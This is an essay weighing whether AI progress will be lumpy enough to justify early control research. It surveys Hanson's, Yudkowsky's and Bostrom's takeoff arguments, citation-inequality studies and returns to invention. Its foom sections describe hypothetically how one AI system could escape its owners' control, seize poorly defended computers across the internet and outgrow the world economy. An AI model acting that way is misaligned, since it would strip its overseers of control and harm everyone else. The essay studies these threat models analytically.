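# Would AI progress be lumpy enough to justify early control efforts? A comparison with earlier technologies

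## What does it mean for progress to be lumpy, and why does it matter for safety work?

Progress in a technology is lumpy when most of it comes from a few large advances, and smooth when it comes from many small ones. In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), the word mostly comes up in arguments about when to work on safety. If AI improves in small steps, engineers will probably meet its dangers in weak systems before strong ones, and can fix problems as they go. If one step could put a single system far ahead of all others, someone would have to work out how to control it before it was built.

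In June 2022 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a long-standing sceptic in this debate, ended his blog post *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* by asking why AI advances would be so much lumpier than earlier technical advances "as to justify very early control efforts". If they would not be, he asked, why is AI risk a priority now? Early control efforts means starting research and setting rules for controlling AI systems before those systems exist.

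Hanson begins from a scenario in which AI behaves like earlier broad categories of technology, such as energy or transport. Many competing suppliers sell AI systems with similar abilities at similar prices. Those abilities rise gradually, and no faster than customers can put them to use. The systems slowly take over particular tasks from people, and on average each is about as specialised as a human worker is today. People mostly deal with problems as they appear. Hanson wrote this five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He put AI's share of the economy below 5% and thought it had a long way to go.

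Competition provides most of the protection in this scenario. Workers can leave an employer who exploits them too much, and every army has other armies to fear. Hanson expects AIs in such roles to face the same limits, from rival AIs and from people with AI advisers. In his example of a small loss of control, a taxi firm's scheduling AI stops sending cars to waiting passengers, and the firm quickly notices and replaces it. An AI that ran the whole firm, or an army, and stopped answering to its owners could do much more damage before they cut off its supplies. Hanson likens that case to a coup by human managers or generals, a danger that societies already know and have ways to guard against. Outsiders have little reason to care how a firm controls its AI, as long as the firm has enough liability insurance to pay for the harm it does.

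Hanson acknowledges that all of this assumes AI will advance and spread as past technologies did. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*, expect advances in general-purpose AI to be far lumpier. Hanson associates Yudkowsky with a scenario called foom, a local intelligence explosion in which one initially small AI project quickly becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* contrasts the single intelligence in this scenario with the population of AIs that Hanson expects.

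### Lumps, trends and scope

Lumpiness describes how total progress is divided among individual advances. Bergal (2019), who interviewed Hanson for the research group AI Impacts, describes it as the extent to which a few big improvements, rather than a steady series of small ones, will drive AI. She notes that, according to Hanson, events should come with plenty of warning if progress is not lumpy.

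The size of the steps matters to anyone worried about one team getting ahead, because a lead of a few large steps is a much bigger advantage than a lead of a few small ones. Suppose AI improves tenfold on some measure. If the gain comes from 100 separate advances of about 2.3% each, compounded, a team that keeps its discoveries secret and stays five advances ahead has a system about 12% better than its rivals' systems. That may win it customers, but the rivals need only five small discoveries to draw level. If the whole gain comes from one advance, the team that finds it has a system ten times better than anyone else's, and the rivals make up no ground until they find or copy the same thing. Ten advances of 26% would be an intermediate case, where a lead of one step is modest and a lead of five is more than threefold.

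The example does not show how much a lead matters. In some contests a 12% edge is enough to win everything, but in others a tenfold edge on one measure matters little because something else decides the outcome.

A discontinuity is an advance that arrives well before the past trend predicted it. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures the size of such jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure had been rising by two units a year, stood at 600 five years ago and now stands at 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate but took only five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts counts a jump of 10 to 100 years as moderate and one of at least 100 years as large. It calls a jump of any size robust if the old trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departs from it, which is a partly subjective judgment.

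Because the unit is years of progress at the old pace, the same lump can score very differently in different fields. If the 100 small advances in the example had arrived once a year, a single tenfold step would equal a century of progress. If they had arrived monthly, it would equal a little over eight years, which is below the ten-year threshold. A jump in a fast-moving field can therefore give its finder an enormous lead and still look small on AI Impacts' scale.

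Small ideas can also add up to a sudden jump in ability. *Lumpiness*, an entry on a wiki kept by Issa Rice, describes how this could happen. A system needs many small insights, and most of them barely improve it until one more takes it past a threshold, like the last missing gear in a machine. Hanson seems to have in mind a different pattern, in which each small insight makes the system a little better. Evidence that research ideas come in small pieces supports his conclusion only if abilities grow gradually as the ideas accumulate.

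What counts as a lump also depends on scope, meaning how wide a class of tasks or products a measure covers, from a single benchmark to all of AI or the whole economy. Hanson accepts that narrow fields jump, but argues that the jumps tend to average out over wider ones. If one of 100 equally important fields improves tenfold while the others stand still, their geometric mean, a common way to average growth, rises by about 2.3%, which is one of the small steps in the example above. (A plain average would rise by 9%.) When different fields jump at different times, the average rises fairly steadily.

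The averaging fails if a single advance improves all hundred fields together, and foom needs roughly this kind of advance. Hanson observes that it would have to be large relative to "mental tasks" in general, a broader category than energy, transport or shelter, so it would be a bigger breakthrough than a revolution in any of those. People who expect such an advance tend to think that most mental work shares a common core, so one discovery about that core would improve everything. Hanson doubts that there is a common core to being better at things.

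### Fast, sudden and concentrated

Much of the argument about AI is about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, whether in one place or in many. People often ask whether takeoff will be slow or fast, but these words have caused much confusion because they can refer to how quickly AI improves, whether it improves in jumps, or how many projects are involved.

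Bostrom defined takeoff speeds by duration. In AI Impacts' summary, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano instead used the order of events, calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, several times the world economy's growth rate in recent decades, so even a "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense would feel very quick to anyone living through it.

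*“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that smooth progress could well take less calendar time than sharp progress, because in a smooth takeoff AI helps to build better AI throughout, while in a sharp one nobody seriously applies AI to AI development until near the end. A reader's comment under the post gives an example. If the first AI able to transform the economy takes 3 × 10³³ arithmetic operations to train, and superintelligence takes 10³⁴, developers who keep adding computing power at a steady rate might get from one to the other in a year, with no jump anywhere on the curve. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* makes a similar point about feedback. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the whole range of human mental work.) If each improvement makes the next one slightly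 quicker, no step is strictly a discontinuity, though the result could look very like one from outside. Conversely, a field can leap once and then stand still for decades.

Whether one project or many hold the most capable systems is also a separate question. In a remark that opens *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”*, Richard Ngo says he would now rather ask where a takeoff falls between concentrated (inside one organisation in one country) and distributed (across many organisations and countries) than whether it is fast or slow. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* uses a single model to answer separately whether AI ability jumps, how fast the economy grows afterwards, and whether many comparably powerful systems share the ability.

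The AI market could become concentrated even without lumpy innovation. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson discusses a report by Eric Drexler that imagines advanced AI as many narrow services, often from separate firms. Hanson calls the issue task lumpiness, meaning how wide a range of tasks it pays to bundle into one system. Drexler's critics reply that a unified agent would do most things better than a collection of services. If they are right, a few very broad systems could come to dominate the market through many small improvements. Hanson compares this with the old prediction that capitalism would end in a handful of giant firms, which he says most scholars no longer believe.

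### From lumps to early control

With the terms separated, the case for early control work that Hanson is questioning can be laid out as a chain.

1. AI advances come in unusually large lumps, even when the measure covers mental work as a whole.
2. A lump of that size lets one system dominate the world.
3. Once a system dominates, nobody has a chance to correct mistakes in its design.
4. Therefore people must work out how to control such a system beforehand.

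Hanson mainly disputes the claim that progress will be lumpy, which he thinks is out of line with the history of innovation in general, and of tools, computers and machine learning in particular. AI Impacts has reviewed a range of arguments that AGI will bring a large discontinuity and found none that raises its estimate above the very low base rate for technologies in general, though it regards the question as open. It says the answer matters for planning because a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world, arguably requires a large discontinuity. So does a scenario in which the whole outcome depends on one deployment. If a discontinuity is less likely, there is less reason to prepare for either scenario.

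A lead on some measure of ability may not be enough to overpower everyone else, especially if rivals can copy what produced it. Dominance may also be possible without a lump. According to *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, another page on Rice's wiki, Yudkowsky expects both a discontinuity and a decisive advantage, while Hanson and Christiano expect neither. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, expects no discontinuity but thinks one project could still get decisively ahead. The page describes this combination as unstable, since anyone with that much power could probably bring about a discontinuity soon afterwards. Kokotajlo later conceded, in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, that a key argument in his original essay was flawed. If some version of his view holds up, though, the case for early work no longer depends on progress being lumpy.

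The claim that domination leaves no room for correction is less controversial. Hanson seems to grant it for the sake of argument, since he asks only why advances would be lumpy enough to justify early efforts. He still disputes the conclusion that early efforts are justified, because he doubts that people can learn much about controlling systems they have not yet seen. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says his general rule is to wait until a problem appears in substantial form unless someone can argue that the case is an exception, and foom would be such an argument.

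The argument can be worth taking seriously even if its premises are uncertain. If each of the three premises has a 50% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, there is a one-in-eight chance that all three hold. Hanson accepts small groups exploring unlikely scenarios on budgets that match the odds, but he objects that so many of the people who take the long-term future seriously have made this scenario their default.

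He also says he is puzzled that many experts on AI risk reject Yudkowsky's scenario but still call the work urgent. The chain cannot be their reason, so they need a different reason to start now that holds even if progress is gradual and spread among many competing suppliers.

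## How could one AI system outgrow the rest of the world?

Hanson thinks foom is unlikely, but in a 2017 blog post he set out the steps it would involve. One AI system and the small team that supports it start with little money, computing power or ability by world standards. The team finds a big innovation in the system's architecture, or overall design, that makes the system much better at its work. With its help, the team soon finds several related innovations that improve it further. Everyone else, including other AI teams, improves much less in the meantime.

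Once the team has put these innovations to use, its system is better than the rest of the world at some key task. That task might be theft, where the system takes resources from others and stops them from taking any back. It might also be innovation, where the system improves its own ability to do a wide range of mental work. Either skill lets it build up resources until it is more powerful than the rest of the world economy, and the whole process takes between hours and months. Hanson compares the system's position to that of the first team to make an atomic bomb, if that team had also had the means to take over the world with it. In a variant without the great idea, the system grows past a natural threshold, beyond which a larger system can do far more than its extra size would suggest.

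Someone can believe that machines will soon far surpass people, and that a world full of them will grow much faster than ours, without believing in foom. Foom also requires that a team which starts out tiny can become vastly better at improving its own system than everyone else combined, including other teams doing the same kind of work. An argument for foom therefore has to explain both why progress would suddenly speed up and why the speed-up would stay within one team. Most of the arguments below are much more about the speed-up than about why it would stay within one team.

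### Self-improvement and the chain reaction

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design better machines than people can. He called the result an intelligence explosion. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* applies his argument to hundreds of millions of automated AI researchers and predicts that they would fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. That explosion would take place in a huge population of AIs, which is quite different from Hanson's small team.

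Yudkowsky argued for the small-team version in a long exchange with Hanson in late 2008, on a blog they then shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to develop tools that help improve one another and to keep its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

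The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools. Engelbart's team built much of what he planned, and in 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. But the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubts that a trip forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Building such tools takes thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

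*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) explains such failures with an idea from nuclear physics. It retells the story of the first self-sustaining chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team set off in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction in a uranium pile grows if k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes, is above 1, and cannot sustain itself if k is below 1. Fermi had calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of his pile, although the 57th layer was much like the 56 below it. With that layer in place and the last control rod far enough out, k was 1.0006 and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. Fermi kept the pile running for 28 minutes, long enough for the intensity to double 14 times, or grow about 16,000-fold.

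In self-improving software, the rough equivalent of k is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky's *Recursion, Magic* (2008) gives the example of an optimising compiler, which makes other programs run faster and can also optimise itself. Suppose the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster, and the speed gained on each pass lets it find a fifth as much improvement on the next, so k is 0.2. The total gain rises from 20% to 24% to 24.8% but never passes 25%, because 0.2 + 0.2² + 0.2³ + ... = 0.25.

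EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, came closer to recursive self-improvement. It revised its own rules of thumb, including its rules for revising rules, and it became champion at a space war game called Traveller without having played a human before. But its improvements led to too few new ones, and its progress stalled even with Lenat helping to prune its rules. Yudkowsky gives a similar answer about Engelbart. A computer might make people 10% better at some of the work that goes into better computers, but people still have to do the rest. Things might have gone differently if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

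So an AI that could do AI research as well as its makers might push k above 1, though earlier tools had left it below 1. This explains well how a small change could have a huge effect, but it gives no estimate of k for any actual AI. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody could calculate k as Fermi did, because every improvement to a program is a different invention.

Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) argues that AI is unlikely to improve at a moderate pace. It contrasts steady improvement, y = mt, with improvement that feeds on itself, dy/dt = my, which has the exponential solution y = e^(mt). Once an AI does its own research, Yudkowsky expects progress either to peter out or to become extremely fast, because only an exactly right law of diminishing returns would keep it gradual. One reader objected that m can take any value, with no line between slow and fast, which is true of the equation. With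 m at 5% a year, ability doubles about every 14 years, close to the fifteen years that Hanson gives as the doubling time of the world economy. Yudkowsky replied to a different reader that the speeds people find manageable are a narrow band among all possible speeds, so an AI would probably improve either more slowly or more quickly than that. This is a guess about the likely size of m, and he thought the subject too messy for numerical predictions.

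*Hard Takeoff* also describes ways for an AI to get more out of what already exists. A system might be improving so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. If it then took over poorly defended computers across the internet, it could have 10,000 times the computing power. Even if that made its work only ten times faster, the changes would take five years, and every later improvement would apply to the larger system. Yudkowsky expects another jump when an AI understands its own field well enough to rewrite the standard textbook. He comes closest to explaining why one team would pull away when he adds that programmers who have an insight into intelligence could gain a sudden advantage over those who lack it. It is unclear how long they could keep the insight to themselves.

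### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* puts the feedback loop into an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. The equation is true by definition, so what it predicts depends on how the two quantities behave. Bostrom expects optimization power to rise when AI reaches the human level, because success will attract interest and money. He expects it to rise faster after what he calls the crossover, the point beyond which the system does most of the work of improving itself.

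If optimization power is proportional to intelligence after the crossover, intelligence grows exponentially when recalcitrance is constant, only linearly when recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, and faster than exponentially when recalcitrance falls. Bostrom thinks recalcitrance could be very low around the human level. Researchers might find one last key insight when everything else is ready, a machine that had learned to read well might quickly absorb the internet, or a project might buy many times more hardware. He thinks recalcitrance is high for organisations, since a vast amount of effort makes the world only a couple of percent more productive each year. He concludes that a takeoff lasting years or less is likely, though he does not rule out a slow one.

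In *Superintelligence 6*, one of her notes for a reading group on the book, the researcher Katja Grace reconstructs this argument in ten steps. She thinks it fails at the stage before the crossover, because it requires either that progress is already explosive by then or that the crossover is close, and Bostrom does not establish either.

Her example is Google. If its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching the internet, a search engine that is 10% faster saves them 0.05% of their time, and Google's next improvements arrive about 1.0005 times as fast. Google would reach the crossover only if its products did most of what its staff now do themselves or buy from others. If those products organised the employees' thoughts, drove their cars and so on, a 10% improvement in all of them might make the staff close to 10% more productive. Most projects are far from that point because they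 depend on the rest of the world for most of what they use.

Grace also asks why an AI that could gain so much from reading the internet would not have read it already, before reaching the human level. Large language models have confirmed her point, since developers train them on enormous amounts of internet text from the start. One of her readers suggested that the ability to use the internet this way might itself appear suddenly, but added that this jump would then need explaining.

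Bostrom argues that one project might go through a takeoff alone. He expects the gaps between rival projects to resemble those between different countries' first nuclear weapons and rockets, which were years or decades. If a takeoff lasts weeks, the leading project would complete it before any other project started its own.

### Thresholds, simple ideas and spare hardware

Grace later started AI Impacts' list of reasons to expect a jump because the debate seemed to her to have changed very few minds. In *Will AI see sudden progress*, Grace (2018) is still unconvinced by any of these reasons, but says she is probably missing something, since so many thoughtful people expect a local takeoff.

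Several entries concern unused resources. Human brains are only a few times larger than those of other apes but achieve far more, so adding hardware to an AI might also bring outsized gains. AI Impacts replies that if hardware were such a cheap way to improve AI, developers would already be using a great deal of it. The argument works only if the opportunity appears suddenly, for instance because someone finds a new algorithm that can exploit the hardware.

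Another proposed route is copying, which can multiply the effect of a jump in capability, but it is hard to see how it could cause one. Finding and training a good system takes much more computing power than running one copy of it, so a developer could run a vast number of copies of the first AGI on the day it is finished. But most software is easy to copy, and a new audio player does not transform the world, since nearly everyone already has one that is only slightly worse.

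Other arguments hold that steady technical progress can bring a sudden payoff when it crosses a threshold. For example, a slightly better boat may be the first that can reach the next island. In reply, AI Impacts imagines that a gun firing at just over 500 metres a second is a hundred times more useful than one firing at just under. Manufacturers would then pay up to nearly a hundred times more to make the faster gun, and buyers would pay accordingly, so the speed of guns may jump without a jump in value for money. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern, with a large jump in explosive power per kilogram but no obvious one in cost-effectiveness. This reply works only if people know where the threshold is. Otherwise nobody spends extra to reach it, and whoever crosses it gets a windfall.

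The most important threshold might be human ability, because in a world that people run, an AI that went from slightly worse than a person to slightly better could change a great deal. AI Impacts doubts that this is one threshold, because people differ widely in skill and machines will pass them at different times on different tasks. Bostrom, following Yudkowsky, regards the distance between a village idiot and Einstein as tiny on the full scale of possible minds, in which case an AI might cross the human range quickly. A related argument is that a machine must match people at everything before it can replace them, and by then will far exceed them at some things. For example, a driverless car that is safe enough for the road may be much better than any human driver at noticing bicycles. But people can often use a machine's strengths before it replaces them, as drivers already do with computer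 navigation.

Some people think mental work has a common core. That core might be one simple algorithm, and whoever found it would get most of the benefit of AI at once. AI Impacts points out that inventors have found many simple things before, but large jumps in progress have been rare.

Many of these replies compare AI with other products, which share the feature the argument attributes to AI but seldom advance in jumps. This is a fair answer to arguments about copying or replacing older methods. It is a weaker answer to arguments about self-improvement or overtaking people, because AI would be unusual in those respects.

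### Did better brains or culture set people apart?

Humans are the only known case of something like a jump in general intelligence. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* notes that people and chimpanzees share about 95% of their genetic material and separated only a few million years ago, yet people build cities and chimpanzees do not. Yudkowsky suggests that brains may have needed one last part, after which everything else worked far better. Alternatively, one change may have led to another, from understanding others to understanding oneself, then to language and politics, and so to stronger selection for intelligence. He calls the case only a light suggestion of a threshold, because a few million years is long enough for a lot of complex adaptation. In *New report*, a 2013 post introducing a longer paper, he proposes that the growth of human ancestors' brains shows that extra brain size was becoming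 more valuable, presumably because the wiring was improving.

One answer is that evolution selected for short-term survival and reproduction, not for skill at science or engineering, and it is unclear that early humans were much better at surviving and reproducing than their relatives. If evolution had selected for scientific ability all along, AI Impacts argues, it could probably have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were somewhat worse at science than we are. AI developers do aim for useful mental work, so they should build systems at the intermediate stages that evolution skipped.

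Another answer is culture. People can pass on what they learn, so each generation starts with more knowledge, and this accumulated knowledge may explain much of the gap between people and apes. When researchers gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and human toddlers, the toddlers did about as well as the chimpanzees on spatial understanding, calculation and causality, and were far ahead only at learning from others. Toddlers' brains are still developing, so this is weak evidence about adults. The timing also fits, since people with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed, and most of humanity's power over the rest of nature has come since. Yudkowsky himself explains that later period largely through culture, with farming leading to trade, trade to records of debts, and those records to writing.

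Culture alone cannot explain what humans can do, because a chimpanzee that grows up among people does not learn algebra. Something in the human brain lets us absorb what others know. If that ability has a threshold, an AI that crossed it might become good at a great many tasks at about the same time, and progress measured by the number of tasks AI can do would look very lumpy.

The culture account is a problem for foom, though, because a stock of knowledge that one AI can read is usually open to its rivals too. Humans also pulled ahead of the apes as a whole species, over thousands of generations, with many groups learning from one another. In the 2008 debate, Hanson observed that our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, while farming and industry left far smaller gaps between winners and losers. He attributed the smaller gaps mainly to information leaking more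 easily.

Yudkowsky replies in *Hard Takeoff* that a thousand scientists who read each other's papers are not equal to one scientist who has read them all and can connect their contents directly, just as four chimpanzees do not add up to one human. On this view, a single AI could do alone what people need a community to do. If he is right, one system might keep up with a whole research field, but to outgrow the rest of the world it would still have to gain this ability well before its competitors did.

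### Hanson's case against a local explosion

In his 2014 review of *Superintelligence*, Hanson complained that the book hardly discussed how one project could get so far ahead. He thinks "intelligence" just means being good, on average, at many mental tasks. Brains do this with many well-honed modules, and software does it with libraries of modules that programmers have built up over decades. A system that performs well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules. A project would have to improve thousands of them to become a much better innovator across that range, and Hanson thinks that is far more innovation than a project the size of those that built the first nuclear weapons or rockets could produce.

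He did not expect a better overall design to overcome this either. He had worked as an AI researcher for nine years, ending in the 1990s, and had never seen one reasonable choice of architecture do hugely better than another. In his experience, getting lots of details right mattered more. Much of the progress in software seemed to him to come from cheaper hardware, which anyone could buy and which made old ideas practical. He also doubted that a team could specialise in innovation itself, because being much better at learning would mean being better at hundreds of particular kinds of learning.

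His objection to the feedback loop does not depend on any of this. Better software helps people write better software, but it helps those outside the project nearly as much as those inside, so the whole world speeds up and the project gains little on it. A project could keep its improvements secret, but it would then lose the income from selling them, which it needs in order to grow. This argument about income is incomplete, because a project with rich backers can do without sales for years, and the lost income hardly matters if a takeoff lasts only a few weeks.

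Hanson illustrates his view with someone in the year 1000 who has heard that something powerful called "industry" is coming and that it involves iron and coal. This person might imagine a blacksmith forging an industry and using it to command everyone in town to bow down. But industry needed thousands of inventions and thousands of people in thousands of places. Hanson thinks one project is equally unlikely to invent superintelligence. The comparison depends on his theory of intelligence. If most mental skills do share a common core, it is more plausible that one project could invent superintelligence.

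A reader of the review objected that ideas can reorganise what already exists. Ignaz Semmelweis cut deaths in his hospital by having doctors wash their hands, and Malcolm McLean changed world trade by shipping goods in standard metal boxes. Neither idea needed thousands of new parts, but both were easy to copy, and neither left its inventor in charge of medicine or trade.

Hanson did concede one route to a sudden gain, through brain emulation. An emulation is a computer copy of a particular human brain, and one that almost works is not much use. The first to work properly could therefore move a great deal of existing intelligence into machines at once, without anyone having to invent it piece by piece. Hanson expected emulations to arrive before other human-level AI. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, considers that order less likely now that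 machine learning has advanced so much faster than brain uploading.

### What Hanson has changed since

Hanson returned to the subject in *Foom Update* in May 2022, when machine-learning systems were performing impressively on a wide range of tasks. He granted that their success suggested that architecture had a substantial effect on performance, going somewhat further than he had in 2014, but added that the effect was not obviously larger than in most earlier AI. He still thought foom unlikely, because the new systems did almost nothing to examine or improve themselves, their values were simple and separate from the rest of the system, and the best system was not far ahead of the second and third. He called these observations weak evidence, since he thought AI more capable than people was still a long way off. His point about self-improvement is now the most dated, because developers use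 AI models to help build new ones.

Hanson doubts foom but thinks rapid economic change is likely. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to his March 2023 post *AI Risk, Again*, quotes his forecast that sometime in the next few centuries the world economy will probably go through a transition lasting about a decade, after which it may double every few months or faster. He still objected to foom in the March 2023 post because ventures and innovations have always been small relative to the world economy. More recently, Byrnes (2025) devoted a long post, *Foom & Doom 1*, to a version of the small-team scenario that needs very little computing power.

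Later in 2023, in an excerpt in *What are reasonable AI fears*, Hanson listed three things he described as quite rare: very lumpy advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. If each occurred independently in one case out of a hundred, all three would occur together once in a million. A reader replied that lumpiness and breadth look correlated, because the ability to self-improve would bring both. If every very lumpy advance were also broad, the chance would be one in ten thousand, and it would be higher still if the project used its lead to protect its secrets.

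## Does innovation come mostly in a few large steps or in many small ones?

Hanson thinks very lumpy advances are rare, mainly because of research on innovation in general. In March 2018 he wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that a "vast literature" finds that most of the value of innovation comes from many small innovations. He allowed a few exceptions, such as nuclear weapons and the origin of humans.

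Hanson was answering Yudkowsky, who saw AlphaGo Zero as a sign that AI progress is lumpy. The program had discarded all human knowledge of the board game Go and played better without it. Hanson replied that one very large earthquake should hardly change anyone's estimate of how earthquakes in general are distributed, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. Yudkowsky had also asked what could change Hanson's mind short of the world ending, so Hanson proposed a test.

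### The citation test

The test uses citations because Hanson assumes that bigger advances receive more of them. If a few big advances account for most of a field's progress, a few papers should then receive an unusually large share of its citations. He thought the data should show this even if only machine learning were lumpy, and only in the previous five years. He predicted that recent machine-learning citations would not be much more unequal than those in most fields through history.

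Hanson took his benchmark from *Science of science*, by Fortunato, Bergstrom and colleagues (2018), a review published in *Science* that month. Raw citation counts differ greatly between fields, so the review divides each paper's count by the average for its field and year. The distributions of citations for most fields then nearly coincide.

That result comes from *Universality of citation distributions* (Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano, 2008), which studied 14 fields, mostly using articles from 1999. An article with 100 citations was about 50 times as common in developmental biology as in aerospace engineering. But the average article had about 39 citations in developmental biology and fewer than 6 in aerospace engineering. An article in either field had about the same chance of reaching a given multiple of its own field's average, such as three times.

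The shared curve is close to lognormal, meaning that the logarithms of the counts follow a bell curve, with a variance of about 1.3. On such a curve, the top 1% of papers hold about 12% of the citations, the top 10% hold 44%, and the bottom half hold 13%. This gives some support to Hanson's 2019 statement to AI Impacts that the most-cited papers account for a relatively small fraction of all citations. Still, 12% is twelve times what the top 1% would hold if every paper were cited equally. Citations are more unevenly distributed across the work of famous individuals. Frahm and Shepelyansky (2026), in *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities*, found that the top 1% of leading scientists' articles received 30% of their citations.

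The 2008 study is weak evidence about machine learning. Its only computer science category was cybernetics, with 704 articles. The variances for individual fields also ranged from 1.0 to 1.8, which would put the top 1%'s share between 9% and 16%.

### Do all fields have the same curve?

In *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011) checked the result on 184 fields and concluded that the claim of one universal curve is not warranted. Across all fields, 10% of articles had more than 2.36 times their field's average number of citations. If every field had the same curve, chance would put that share below 9% or above 11% in about 13 fields. They found 55 such fields. The share ran from 7% in crystallography to 14% in research on paper and wood. Mostly the same fields stood out among articles from 1994, so chance alone doesn't explain the differences.

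Many of the differences came from uncited articles, which Radicchi and colleagues had left out. Without them, only 23 of 176 fields fell outside the 9–11% range, against about 14 expected by chance. The general shape also seems to be common. *Statistical validation of a global model* reports that only 30 of 2,184 journals had citation counts inconsistent with a lognormal curve, though lognormal curves can be wide or narrow.

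Waltman and colleagues suggest that the remaining differences may be real, because some fields may depend more on a few highly influential papers. But the fields where the most papers scored high relative to the field's average were mainly in engineering, materials science and the social sciences, where articles get few citations. In petroleum engineering, about two-thirds of articles had no citations after ten years. A simpler explanation is that petroleum engineers seldom cite papers, and it would be odd if their field advanced in bigger leaps than evolutionary biology.

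The match between fields is also much worse when researchers count citations over three years instead of ten. This is a problem for applying Hanson's test to the last five years of machine learning, because those papers haven't had ten years to collect citations.

Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, have since measured something close to what he asked for. They used the Gini coefficient to calculate how unequally each year's citations were spread across 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. The coefficient is 0 when every paper gets the same number of citations and close to 1 when one paper gets nearly all of them. It stayed around 0.60 until 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It then rose to a peak of 0.69 before falling slightly. If citation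 counts were lognormal throughout, the share going to the top 1% of papers would have risen from about 13% to about 19% at the peak.

By this measure, computer science became lumpier as AI took off, which counts somewhat against Hanson's prediction. But the figures cover all of computer science, are limited before 2012, and are not compared with other fields over the same years. A level of 0.69 is also not extraordinary. *Universality of citation distributions for academic institutions and journals* (2014) gives an average of 0.67 for papers grouped by institution and 0.58 for papers grouped by journal, although the measures may not be fully comparable.

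The rise could also come from researchers crowding into AI. Lu and colleagues found that 54% of the moves researchers made between subfields ended in AI. Newcomers who all cite the same few papers make citations more unequal, even if the advances in those papers are no bigger than earlier ones. But the newcomers may have come because the advances were unusually big.

### What inventions earn

Returns vary far more between inventions than citations do between papers. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, examined eight data sets on inventions and innovations from firms and universities, and found that the top 10% captured between 48% and 93% of total returns. Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, give the details.

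| Sample | Number of cases | Share of value in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| German patents | 772 | 88% |
| German patents on US inventions | 222 | 81–85% |
| Harvard patent licences | 118 | 84% |
| Patent licences of six US universities | 350–466 a year | 91.5–93% |
| Venture capital investments in start-ups, two samples | 383 and 670 | 62% and 59% |
| High-technology companies after going public | 110 | 62% |
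| New drugs, 1970s and 1980–84 | 98 and 66 | 55% and 48% |

The first two samples rest on surveys and interviews, and include only patents whose owners paid renewal fees for the full term, from 1977 to 1995. Many less valuable patents must have lapsed before then, so the top 10% of all patents probably held an even larger share. The drug figures may also be too low, because the underlying estimates used the same profit margin for every drug, and best-sellers probably had higher margins.

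The sample of public companies shows how much a single case can matter. The researchers set aside an imaginary $1,000 for each of the 110 companies in 1983, kept it in a stock index until the company went public, and then invested it in the company's shares. By the end of 1995 the total was $534,580. Three companies, Adobe, Concord Computing and Amgen, accounted for 39% of it. The original search missed Microsoft, in which $1,000 would have become $129,958. Including it would have raised the total by almost a quarter.

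These figures are evidence against the claim that most of the value lies in many small innovations, if "small" means an ordinary patent. They are more compatible with Hanson's doubts about foom, because the top 10% of 772 patents is still 77 inventions, while foom requires one advance, or a few related ones within the same team, to outweigh nearly everything else.

### Why both descriptions can sound right

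The Pareto distribution, a standard model for very unequal quantities, helps show how far apart the two sides are. It makes the number of advances worth at least V proportional to V^(−α), where α is called the tail exponent. The smaller α is, the more of the total value the largest advances account for. If α is above 1, the top fraction p of advances accounts for a share of p^(1 − 1/α). For example, when α is 1.5, the top 1% account for 0.01^(1/3), or about 22%, of the value.

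| Tail exponent | Top 10% hold | Top 1% hold | Top 0.01% hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 32% | 10% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 46% | 22% | 5% |
| 1.1 | 81% | 66% | 43% |

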